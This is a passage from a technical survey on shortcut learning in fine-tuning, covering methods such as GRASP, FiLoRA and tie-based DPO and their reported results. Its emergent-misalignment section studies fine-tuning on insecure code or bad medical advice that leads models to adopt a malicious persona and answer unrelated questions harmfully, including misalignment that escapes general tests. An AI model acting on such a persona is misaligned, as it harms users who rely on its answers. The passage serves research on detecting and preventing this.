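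After fine-tuning on ImageNet, StarFT reached 40.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 25.9% for the original CLIP and 21.5% for the same kind of fine-tuning without the penalty. It still misclassified most of the worst group. Its average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet was 64.4%, up from 60.6% without the penalty.

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) describes the task features instead of the shortcut. A language model lists the parts that identify a class, such as "long beak", and a segmentation model locates them in each image. Fine-tuning then adjusts an image classifier so that its relevance maps, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, concentrate on those regions and avoid the background. The fine-tuning uses three images per class from half of the ImageNet classes.

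The project page for *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* reports that accuracy rose from 33.3% to 54.3% on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions, and from 13.3% to 27.8% on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural images. A table in the paper gives smaller gains on the same two datasets for the classes used in fine-tuning, from 36.0% to 43.5% and from 14.9% to 23.0%. If both sets of figures describe the same model, the classes left out of fine-tuning must have gained much more than the ones included, so the smaller figures are safer to rely on. None of these figures measures worst-group accuracy.

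### When a minority group is missing

Reweighting can't help a group with no training examples, because there is nothing to weight. Whether a filter can help depends on where its information about the shortcut comes from.

If only one group is missing, one class still appears with both values of the shortcut, and the difference between those two groups gives a direction for the shortcut. Park and colleagues tested this case on coloured digits. Worst-group accuracy was 59.6% with SCER, 44.1% with group DRO, 16.3% with resampling and 9.7% with standard training. Group DRO's gain over standard training presumably came from the minority group that was still present.

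If both minority groups are missing, the bird and the background always change together, and the training data alone can't separate them. In the example with the representation $(s, t)$, the estimated direction becomes $(1, 1)$, and subtracting it leaves $t - s$, which is zero for every training image. The filter then erases the bird along with the background. Information about the shortcut must come from somewhere else:

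| Method | Source of information | Both minority groups missing |
|---|---|---|
| Linear removal, LEACE, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC | Examples with and without the shortcut | Only with extra images, such as landscapes without birds |
| SCER | Group averages | No, because no class has both backgrounds |
| Invariance Pair Guidance | Edited pairs | Yes, 86.3% on Waterbirds |
| StarFT | Words for likely shortcuts | Possible, but tested only without fine-tuning on the biased data |
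| Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning | Words and image regions for the task features | Possible, but not tested on groups |

The evidence in this situation is strongest for edited pairs, provided that someone can change the shortcut without changing anything else. This is easy when the shortcut is a background or a watermark, but hard when it is an attribute such as gender. For a watermark, the same pairs could also be used to find the direction that a linear filter should remove, because the average difference between the two versions of each image captures the watermark but not the class.

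## Filtering the shortcut out of an adapter

A defence can filter an adapter's weight update instead of the model's representations. This matters because adapters learn shortcuts easily, despite their small size.

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, added an irrelevant token, such as a date, to the training texts of one class and then fine-tuned language models with LoRA to classify texts. In one experiment, every training text of the chosen class contained a single such token, and the adapter had rank 64. At test time, all 25,000 texts contained the token, whatever their class:

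| Model | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Trained with the token in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Trained with the token in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

The total matches the size of the IMDB test set, which has 12,500 film reviews in each class. If these are the IMDB reviews, the model in the last row classified at most 512 of the 12,500 reviews in class 0 correctly, so its worst-group accuracy was at most 4.1%. The token never appeared with the other class in the training data, as in a Waterbirds training set where every bird matches its background. In further tests, the token's position and type (a date, a country name or a piece of markup) made little difference.

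### Why the effect of rank reverses

Mateos Salles and colleagues also added tokens to only half of the texts in the chosen class. They measured reliance on the tokens as accuracy on test texts with tokens placed as in training, minus accuracy on clean texts. As the rank increased, this gap grew when they added one token per text, but usually shrank when the added tokens amounted to 10% of each text's length.

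Competition for capacity is a plausible explanation. In a review of 200 tokens, one date is a faint signal. A rank-1 adapter lowers the loss most by using its single direction for sentiment, while a larger adapter has room to learn the date as well. Twenty dates are a much stronger signal, so the rank-1 adapter uses its direction for them, and only a larger adapter also learns the sentiment. The paper gives a similar explanation, in which a low rank acts as regularisation when the shortcut is weak, but does not test it directly.

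The benefit of a high rank under heavy contamination is less certain than it first appears. These are the gaps in percentage points:

| Dataset and model | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 22 million parameters, 500 steps | 20.1 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| IMDB, 22 million parameters, 30,000 steps | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| IMDB, 3 billion parameters (OpenELM) | 8.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
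| CommonSenseQA, 3 billion parameters (OpenELM) | 4.6 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 8.8 |

The gap can't exceed 100% minus the clean accuracy, so a model that has barely learned the task has the most room for a large gap. Most of the difference between ranks disappears with longer training, which suggests that it arose partly because the rank-1 adapter learned the task more slowly. On CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the gap for the same 3-billion-parameter model more than doubled between rank 1 and rank 16. Changing the rank is therefore not a dependable defence. Using a larger model isn't either, since one with 24 billion parameters still had a gap of 12.3 points on IMDB.

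### Checking and cleaning the text

A model that relies on one token tends to concentrate its attention there. If $a_j$ is the share of attention that token $j$ receives, the entropy

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log_2 a_j$$

measures how widely the attention is spread. It is zero when one token gets everything and about 7.6 bits when 200 tokens share it equally. Mateos Salles and colleagues found that the entropy for the contaminated class was always below 95% of the entropy for the other class, and they suggest this threshold as a warning sign. It is a reason to inspect the data rather than proof of a shortcut. They developed it on their smallest model, and a class with shorter texts would also tend to have lower entropy.

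One can also check the data before training by measuring how well each token alone predicts the label. With two equally common classes, an ordinary word leaves nearly 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, while a token that appears in only one class leaves none. If the shortcut consists of many different dates, each may be too rare to stand out, so it helps to count all dates as one token.

Paraphrasing the training texts with another language model removed some shortcuts. In one test, it cut the rate of successful manipulation from 50.1% to 18.8%. It worked well on leftover markup but poorly on names and numbers that read as part of the sentence, because a faithful paraphrase tends to keep them. In settings where more than three quarters of the added tokens survived, manipulation still succeeded 62% to 85% of the time. Grammar correction was not enough either. Because shortcuts can survive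 paraphrasing, the token counts are worth repeating afterward.

### Emergent misalignment as a shortcut

When a model generates text, a shortcut can affect answers unrelated to the training task. The main example is emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this as shortcut learning. The people who built the dataset chose both a task (writing insecure code) and a persona (a programmer who hides flaws on purpose). Every example contains both, so nothing in the data separates them. The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a mixture over the personas $p$ that the model could adopt:

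$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x)$$

Fine-tuning makes the malicious persona more probable for every prompt, including prompts unrelated to code. If this persona gives a harmful answer half the time and other personas never do, raising its probability from 0 to 8% makes 4% of all answers harmful.

The best support for this account is a control experiment by Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025. When they presented the same insecure code as teaching material, which changed only the apparent intention behind it, the broad misalignment did not appear.

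Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested whether the persona lowers the training loss. They estimated a direction for it in the activations of Qwen2.5-32B and measured how the loss changed as they pushed the activations along it. The slope was −0.52 on insecure code, −0.37 on secure code and about zero for a random direction. Adopting the persona made the insecure code easier to predict, but much of the effect also appeared on secure code.

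The persona also mattered less when the update had more capacity. The share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64 and 0.3% when all the weights were trained. This resembles the result for the heavily contaminated film reviews. A small adapter relies on a persona that the model already has, while a larger update can learn to write the insecure code directly. The pattern did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model. Training on bad medical advice also caused about 22% misaligned answers even when all the weights were trained, so more capacity is not a general remedy.

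### GRASP: filtering the gradient

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a filter, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), that doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut:

1. Fine-tune a LoRA adapter in the standard way.
2. Split the update $\Delta W$ of each adapted matrix into its singular components, $\Delta W = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$. Each component responds to one pattern $v_k$ in the layer's input by adding $u_k$ to its output, with strength $\sigma_k$. Save $u_1$ and $v_1$, which belong to the strongest component, and discard the adapter.
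3. Train a new adapter on the same data. At every step, replace the gradient $G$ of each matrix with

$$G' = G - (u_1^{\top} G\, v_1)\,u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

Suppose the matrix is 2 by 2, the shortcut acts on the top-left entry and the task acts on the bottom-right one. The first fine-tune might give

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 6\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 2\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

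The strongest component has $u_1 = v_1 = (1, 0)$. If a gradient in the second fine-tune has 0.3 in the top-left entry, then $u_1^{\top} G\, v_1 = 0.3$, and the filter changes it as follows:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; G' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new adapter can learn the task, but it can't change the top-left entry. The pretrained weights can still use the direction as they did before, which they couldn't do if it were removed from the activations.

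In practice the filter is approximate, because LoRA trains the factors $B$ and $A$ instead of their product, and the AdamW optimiser rescales each gradient. In the medical experiment described below, the component along $u_1 v_1^{\top}$ averaged 72% of the update's size after standard fine-tuning but only 1.5% with GRASP, which kept it to at most 6.1% in each of the 196 adapted matrices. The main drawback of GRASP is that it requires a second fine-tune.

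### The three assumptions and two theorems

The theory splits the gradient of example $i$ into a shortcut part $g_i^S$ and a task part $g_i^T$, and then assumes three things:

1. **Coherence.** The shortcut part has the same direction in every example, so $g_i^S = \alpha_i\, u_S v_S^{\top}$. Only its strength $\alpha_i$ varies, and this is always positive, with mean $\bar\alpha$.
2. **Complexity.** The task part is an average $\mu_T$ plus independent noise with mean zero and a typical size of at most $\tau$. The average is spread about evenly over $r_T$ directions, so its strength in any one direction is at most $\lVert\mu_T\rVert_F/\sqrt{r_T}$, where $\lVert\mu_T\rVert_F$ is its total size.
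3. **Surprise.** The mean shortcut strength $\bar\alpha$ is much larger than $\lVert\mu_T\rVert_F$ and than $\tau/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of examples. The argument is that a pretrained model can already write code but does not expect programmers to hide flaws, so the persona produces the larger gradients.

The first theorem concerns finding the shortcut:

$$|u_1^{\top}u_S|\,|v_1^{\top}v_S| \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{2\lVert\mu_T\rVert_F}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r_T}} - O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

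The left side is 1 if the strongest component matches the shortcut exactly. More data shrinks the last term but not the middle one. If the shortcut is twice as strong as the whole task and the task has 25 directions, the match is at least 0.8, ignoring the noise. If the task has only one direction, the bound is zero, so it doesn't guarantee any match.

The proof bounds the largest singular value from above and below. Let $c$ be the left side of the theorem. Without the noise, the largest singular value is at least $N(\bar\alpha - \lVert\mu_T\rVert_F/\sqrt{r_T})$, because the update is at least this large along the true shortcut direction. It is also at most $N(\bar\alpha c + \lVert\mu_T\rVert_F/\sqrt{r_T})$. If the shortcut dominates, both bounds can hold only when $c$ is close to 1.

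By the second theorem, the filter removes all of the shortcut part of any later gradient except for an error that shrinks as in the first theorem. It removes at most a fraction of the task part on the order of $1/\sqrt{r_T}$, which is roughly a fifth for a task with 25 directions and a tenth for one with 100.

Both results treat $\Delta W$ as a plain sum of gradients with fixed shortcut and task parts. In real training, the gradients change over hundreds of steps as the model learns, so the theorems are useful for explaining why the method could work, but less useful for predicting how well it will work.

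#### When the strongest component is the task

Suppose the task is simple, so that its whole signal lies in one direction and is stronger than the shortcut:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The strongest component is now the bottom-right entry. The filter, applied to the same gradient as before, blocks the task and lets the model learn the shortcut. In a larger matrix, a task of the same total size spread evenly over 25 directions would have a strength of 1 in each, so the shortcut, with a strength of 3, would be the strongest component.

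This example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the third assumption rules it out. But the algorithm removes the strongest component whether or not the assumptions hold. A two-class task such as telling waterbirds from landbirds may well be this simple, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not test GRASP on one.

The paper suggests looking for a gap after the first singular value. The first value averaged 2.3 times the second in the medical experiment and 2.8 times in the political one, while each later value was only 1.1 to 1.4 times the next. A gap shows that one component dominates but not what that component encodes, and the matrix with 3 and 5 has a gap too. The task score after filtering is more informative, since it should drop sharply if the filter has removed the task.

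### What GRASP achieved

#### Insecure code

In the first experiment, researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They collected 100 answers to each of eight unrelated questions, and a judge model scored the answers for misalignment. The task score is the percentage of completions for 1,000 new coding prompts that contain a security flaw. It was 39.9 before fine-tuning.

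| Method | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, incoherent answers removed | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 59.1% | 4.0% | 93.9 |
| Activation ablation, directions from principal components | – | 0.5% | 84.8 |
| Activation ablation, directions from a sparse autoencoder | – | 2.4% | 87.3 |
| Gradient filter with a labelled direction, 1 pass | 1.0% | 0.6% | 78.8 |
| Gradient filter with a labelled direction, 2 passes | 9.8% | 3.3% | 93.6 |
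| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3 |

The fall from 59.1% to 0.0% overstates how much misalignment there was to remove. Most of the 59.1% were incoherent answers that the judge also scored as misaligned, and without them the rate was 4.0%. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the original insecure-code recipe on the same kind of model and found 6.6% among coherent answers, so a rate of a few per cent is typical. Finding no misaligned answers among 800 is still a good result, though it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

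GRASP learned the task more slowly than standard fine-tuning, which took about two passes through the data. After the same number of passes, GRASP had made 86% of the improvement over the original model, and a third pass raised this to 97%.

When the filter's direction was estimated from labelled answers, most of the misalignment returned on the second pass, presumably because the model learned another way to encode the persona. With GRASP, the misalignment did not return even on the third pass.

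#### Medical advice

The second experiment fine-tuned a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters on 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. The task score, from 0 to 5, measures how closely answers to medical questions follow the style of that dataset. A high score means the model still gives bad medical advice, as it was trained to. The aim is to stop this behaviour from spreading to other subjects.

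| Method | Misaligned, incoherent answers removed | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 |
| Activation ablation during training | 1.3% | 2.85 |
| Activation ablation at test time | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |

GRASP reduced misalignment about fivefold without lowering the task score, though that is a drop from only around 20 misaligned answers in 800 to around 4. Ablation during training scored higher on the task than GRASP, and ablation at test time produced less misalignment, so GRASP is a good compromise here rather than the best on either measure. Ablation at test time also made the model refuse to answer 65 times, compared with 10 for GRASP.

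#### Political drift

The third experiment used human-written text. The researchers fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. They judged 600 continuations on subjects such as immigration and healthcare, scoring each 1 if it leaned right, 0 if it leaned left and 0.5 otherwise. Another judge rated the financial content of answers to finance questions from 0 to 5.

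| Model | Political lean | Drift | Financial content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.336 | – | 1.69 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.473 | +0.137 | 0.77 |
| Activation ablation during training | 0.459 | +0.123 | 0.87 |
| Activation ablation at test time | 0.416 | +0.080 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | +0.061 | 0.99 |

GRASP cut the drift by more than half and had the highest content score of the fine-tuned models. But the original model scored higher, at 1.69, and GRASP recovered only about a quarter of the loss from fine-tuning.

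This also makes the drift result harder to interpret. On both measures, the GRASP model falls between the original model and the standard fine-tune, as would a model that had simply learned less from the documents. A second fine-tune that filtered out a random direction could separate the two explanations, but none of the three experiments includes one. This is less of a concern for the insecure-code result because the model did learn its task.

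### Evidence from other gradient filters

Blocking a direction in the gradient does not always work. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on harmful advice and stopped the updates from writing into a set of persona directions. The model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time with the filter and 26.7% without it.

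These directions came from the model's activations before fine-tuning, while GRASP takes its directions from the weight update itself, which may be why GRASP did better. Nadaf also tried directions from the weight updates of already misaligned models, but blocking those lowered the rate only from 22.6% to 20.9%. This doesn't contradict GRASP's results, because GRASP uses the update from the same dataset and filters more of the model's matrices. The results show that the choice of direction matters a great deal, but the evidence for GRASP's choice so far comes from one paper.

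Pushing against a direction is riskier than blocking it. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering along a random direction at the same strength did not increase it. They attribute the rise to the optimiser compensating for the steering by learning the persona more strongly.

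A low misalignment rate on general questions can also be misleading. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which several remedies, such as diluting the harmful data or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, removed misalignment from general tests but not from prompts that resembled the training data. GRASP's misalignment rates come from eight general questions. Asking the same questions in the format of a coding request would be a useful further test.

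### FiLoRA: choosing features by instruction

Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, divide the adapter into groups of weights for different kinds of evidence, such as the plot of a film and the look of its poster. (These are groups of weights, not groups of examples.) A written instruction sets a gate between 0 and 1 for each:

$$W' = W + \sum_k \gamma_k(I)\,\Delta W_k$$

Here $\Delta W_k$ is the update for one kind of evidence and $\gamma_k(I)$ is its gate under instruction $I$. An instruction to judge a film's genre by its plot and ignore the poster might set the plot gate to 0.9 and the poster gate to 0.2.

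The model learns how to set the gates from examples of both kinds of reliance. It trains on the true label when the instruction favours the task features, and on a substitute label when the instruction favours the shortcut. Another model predicts the substitute label from the shortcut alone, e.g. a genre from the poster's colours and lettering. The method therefore requires someone to know the shortcut, and it deliberately teaches the adapter to use the shortcut on request.

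The main measure is sensitivity, i.e. how much the log-probability of the correct label changes when a gate moves slightly:

| Instruction | Sensitivity to task gates | Sensitivity to shortcut gates |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on the task features | 0.184 | 0.071 |
| Neutral | 0.112 | 0.098 |
| Ignore the task features | 0.069 | 0.153 |

The instructions clearly changed which parts of the adapter affected the prediction. With a neutral instruction, the task and shortcut parts had nearly equal influence, so the method protects a model only when someone gives it the right instruction. The ratio of task to shortcut sensitivity also depended on how the adapter was divided. It was 2.47 when the divisions followed kinds of evidence, 1.53 when they followed the model's architecture and 1.08 when they were random.

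A model can be sensitive to the "poster" gate without relying on posters, because the weights behind that gate may have learned something else. The gates also control only the adapter. Closing the poster gate restores the pretrained weights for that part, and the pretrained model may itself rely on posters. Removing the shortcut features from the input gives more direct evidence. When Chung and colleagues did this, FiLoRA's predictions changed less than those of ordinary LoRA or full fine-tuning.

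### Giving the shortcut to another module

*Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts* (Goyal, Qian and colleagues, 2025) supplies the shortcut during training so that the adapter doesn't need to learn it. The adapter enables an image generator to draw a particular person, and is trained by reproducing a photograph of that person. Without the supplied shortcut, it also learns the pose and facial expression in the photograph, and later copies them even when the prompt asks for something else.

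Their method, shortcut-rerouted adapter training, adds a second module that already handles the unwanted features:

$$\min_{\mathcal A}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal L\big(G(\mathcal A(X),\, \mathcal S(C)),\, X\big)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the photograph, $G$ is the image generator, $\mathcal A$ is the adapter, and $\mathcal S$ is a frozen module that receives the pose and expression $C$. The researchers train only $\mathcal A$, then remove $\mathcal S$.

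A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the image is the sum $t + c$ of identity $t$ and pose $c$. An adapter trained alone has to produce both, but if the other module supplies $c$, the adapter only has to produce $t$. The module has to be accurate, because if it supplies only 80% of $c$, the adapter still learns the remaining 20%.

One version of the module is a ControlNet, which guides an image generator with a map of the pose and face. Another is a LoRA adapter trained beforehand to absorb the general style of the training photographs. The table compares the identity adapter trained with each module to the same adapter trained alone. Pose and expression are measured against the image the original generator makes without the adapter.

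| Training | Identity similarity | Expression similarity | Head pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter alone | 0.715 | 0.347 | 16.1° |
| With a style LoRA | 0.671 | 0.458 | 13.3° |
| With a ControlNet | 0.712 | 0.580 | 12.7° |

The ControlNet made the adapter copy much less of the expression and somewhat less of the pose, with almost no loss of identity. The style LoRA lowered identity similarity, perhaps because it had learned some facial features along with the style.

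The same idea should work for classification, although Goyal and colleagues did not try it. Suppose a background-only classifier for Waterbirds gives the correct label a 95% probability when the background matches the bird and 5% when it doesn't. If we add its score to the model's during training, the initial gradient on the combined score is 0.05 for a matching image and 0.95 for a mismatched one. Matching images are 19 times as common, so the two kinds have equal total influence, much as they would after reweighting.

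### What these studies measure

None of these four studies reports worst-group accuracy as its measure of success. Zhu and colleagues show that it is possible for this kind of fine-tuning, since they report it on five benchmarks for a method that they also apply to adapters. The measures used here answer other questions:

| Study | Main measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
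| Mateos Salles and colleagues | Accuracy with added tokens minus clean accuracy | Whether the model benefits from the token | Errors when the token points to the wrong class |
| Gilligan-Lee and colleagues | Average rates of misalignment or political lean | Whether the behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects | Misalignment that appears only on certain kinds of prompt |
| Chung and colleagues | Sensitivity to each gate | Whether instructions change which updates matter | Shortcuts in the frozen model |
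| Goyal and colleagues | Average similarity of identity, pose and expression | Whether the adapter copies less from the photograph | Particular people or poses for which it still copies |

Measuring worst-group accuracy on the classification tasks would require only a test set that combines every label with every shortcut value. The token experiment already has the necessary texts, since the researchers can add the token to texts from either class. Generated text often has no single correct label, but researchers can still divide the prompts by subject and format and report the highest rate of misaligned answers in any group.

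## Shortcuts in instruction tuning and preference tuning

A classifier's groups are easy to list because it chooses from a few labels, but a language model that writes text has no such list, since many different answers to the same prompt can be good. The shortcut is also often a property of the answer itself, such as its length or formatting. A model that has learned such a shortcut writes long answers, or uses a lot of bold type, because similar answers did well in training.

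The groups then have to come from the prompts or from preference pairs. For example, the questions unrelated to coding on which researchers tested GRASP might form one group of prompts. In a preference pair, a person or another model has marked one of two responses to the same prompt as better, so each pair is a classification problem. If length is the shortcut, one group contains the pairs whose preferred response is longer, and the other contains the pairs whose preferred response is shorter. This is the split into "agrees" and "contradicts" that worked well in Alloula and colleagues' experiments.

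Such groups take little work to build because surface features are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. One benchmark in *BiasReducer* (2026) contains only pairs in which the better response has the plainer style. Accuracy on these pairs is nearly equivalent to worst-group accuracy.

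### Three training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers, token by token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses preference pairs and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single responses marked as desirable or undesirable instead of pairs.

For one preference pair, the DPO loss is $-\ln \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $m$ is the margin:

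$$m = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the better response and $y_l$ the worse one. The model being trained is $\pi$, the model before training is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ is a constant. The margin is positive if training has raised the probability of the better response more than that of the worse one. The loss does not depend on why the response is better. If the better response is longer in 90% of the pairs, making long responses more probable lowers the average loss, just as relying on the background does in Waterbirds.

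The best method for resisting shortcuts seems to depend on the task. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their artificial tasks covered mathematical reasoning, following instructions under constraints, and answering questions about a document. The shortcut affected either 10% or 90% of the training data, and more contamination often, but not always, lowered performance. DPO and KTO held up relatively well in mathematics. SFT was stronger on tasks that required a lot of context, although it collapsed on the "omission" version of the document task at 90% contamination.

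Every method scored near zero on some of the instruction-following tasks. These tasks can't show which method resists a shortcut, because a model that hasn't learned the task has no accuracy to lose. The results also come from a single model family in 2025, so practitioners have reason to compare the methods on their own task instead of relying on this ranking.

### Pairs that differ only in the shortcut

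Collecting more preference data of the same kind may not help. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe two reasons why DPO can rely on a shortcut even with unlimited data. Better responses may have more of the shortcut feature on average. The feature may also vary with real differences in quality, which gives it some of their predictive value. Both are properties of the data distribution, so a larger sample from it does not remove them.

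Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the shortcut. They resemble the edited pairs of Surner and colleagues, in which the same bird appears on two backgrounds. Each response in a tie is equally likely to count as the winner, so the expected loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\sigma(m) + \ln\sigma(-m)\right]$$

This loss is lowest when $m = 0$, where it equals 0.69, and it rises to 1.13 at a margin of 2. Training on ties therefore pushes the model towards treating the two responses alike. The push is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie has no effect if the margin is already zero.

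That suggests using the ties with the largest margins, which one can find by running the model without computing gradients. Moya and colleagues tested this rule on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using LoRA adapters. In one task, the model recommended one of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and some fixed noise determined which was better. Seven other fields, such as the age of the building, were correlated with better hotels in training and with worse ones in the test. In the other task, the safer of two responses was always the better one. It usually had more emojis than the other response in training and fewer in the test.

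| Task | Accuracy with 500 random ties | Accuracy with the 500 largest-margin ties |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. Even with selection, the emoji result was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The method also needs a way to change the shortcut without changing the quality of the response. This is easy for emojis and for the fields of an invented hotel, but much harder for length, because shortening an answer usually removes some of its content.

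### Debiasing by DPO

Sometimes the shortcut is an irrelevant fact in the prompt. Nam and Demszky (2026), in *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, asked language models to rate teaching from classroom transcripts and added irrelevant facts about the teacher to the prompts. They measured sensitivity as the average rating with a flattering fact minus the average rating with an unflattering one. On a 7-point scale for classroom management, facts about the teacher's experience moved the ratings of GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite by 0.37 to 1.06 points, and those of the four smaller open models by 0.36 to 0.42. Telling GPT-5 to consider only relevant information did not help.

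Their method, Debiasing-DPO, has the model write its reasoning twice, once with the irrelevant fact in the prompt and once without it. The reasoning written without the fact becomes the better response in a preference pair, and the reasoning written with it becomes the worse one. During training, the prompt for both includes the fact, so the model learns to reason as if it were absent. The full loss adds an SFT term on experts' ratings:

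$$L = w_{\text{DPO}}\,L_{\text{DPO}} + w_{\text{SFT}}\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The second term is necessary because DPO controls only how probable one response is relative to the other, and the model can satisfy it while its ratings become useless. The table shows results for ratings of instructional support. Agreement is the rank correlation with the experts' ratings.

| Training | Qwen 7B: sensitivity | Qwen 7B: agreement | Llama 8B: sensitivity | Llama 8B: agreement |
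|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| SFT on expert ratings | 0.46 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.29 |
| DPO, expert rating preferred | 0.00 | constant output | 0.00 | constant output |
| DPO, model's own unbiased rating preferred | 0.00 | constant output | 0.00 | constant output |
| Debiasing-DPO | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Both plain versions of DPO were perfectly robust because they gave every lesson the same rating. SFT alone left Qwen's bias in place and made Llama's five times as large, although it also gave Llama the best agreement with the experts.

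Across four models, Debiasing-DPO reduced sensitivity by an average of 84%. The reported 52% average gain in agreement is less impressive, because most of it comes from the Llama model in the table, whose agreement started at only 0.08. The other three gained between 10% and 23%. The sensitivity measure can also miss changes in ratings, because it averages signed differences. A model whose ratings rose by a point for half the lessons and fell by a point for the rest would score zero. The average absolute difference would reveal these changes.

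### Group DRO for generated text

Group DRO needs a loss for each group, and a language model has a loss for every token it writes. *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to build groups of tokens for a recommender system. The model reads a task description and the titles of products a user has bought, then writes the title of the next one. Before SFT, the task description and the user's history had about equal influence on the output. After SFT, the task description had 4.7 times as much influence for toys and 6.6 times as much for clothing.

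The shortcut here is to predict a title from the fixed prompt and the words already written, without using the history. After "Harry Potter and the", for example, a model can guess the next word without knowing anything about the user. To find such tokens, the researchers replaced the history with "N/A" and recorded the log-probability of each target token $y_t$:

$$r(y_t) = \ln P(y_t \mid \text{task description},\, y_{<t})$$

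where $y_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the title. Their method, GDRT, clusters the tokens by this score into 2, 5 or 10 groups and trains with group DRO. Its group weights have the same form as those with a penalty for moving away from equal weights, $q_g \propto \exp(L_g/\tau)$. Tokens that are hard to predict without the history tend to have higher losses, so they count more.

The next table compares the two methods on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The hit rate is the share of cases where the user's next product is among the top ten recommendations. For the imbalance score, the researchers divided products into five groups by how predictable their titles are without the user's history. They then compared each group's share of recommendations with its share of users' histories. The score is the gap between the most over-recommended and the most under-recommended group.

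| Dataset | Hit rate, SFT | Hit rate, GDRT | Imbalance, SFT | Imbalance, GDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | 3.30% | 4.05% | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Clothing | 1.56% | 2.46% | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Books | 2.28% | 2.44% | 0.47 | 0.22 |

On NDCG@10, a measure that also rewards placing the right product near the top, GDRT beat the best competing method by an average of 24%. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence than the imbalance scores, because the imbalance scores use groups defined in almost the same way as the training groups. GDRT took about as long to train as SFT.

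Forming groups this way needs no annotation, and it could work wherever one can hide the part of the prompt that should matter. But some tokens are hard to predict even with the history. A group of such tokens, like a group with wrong labels, keeps a high loss and a high weight without teaching the model much. This may be why very small values of $\tau$, which put nearly all the weight on the worst group, lowered accuracy.

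#### Groups of people

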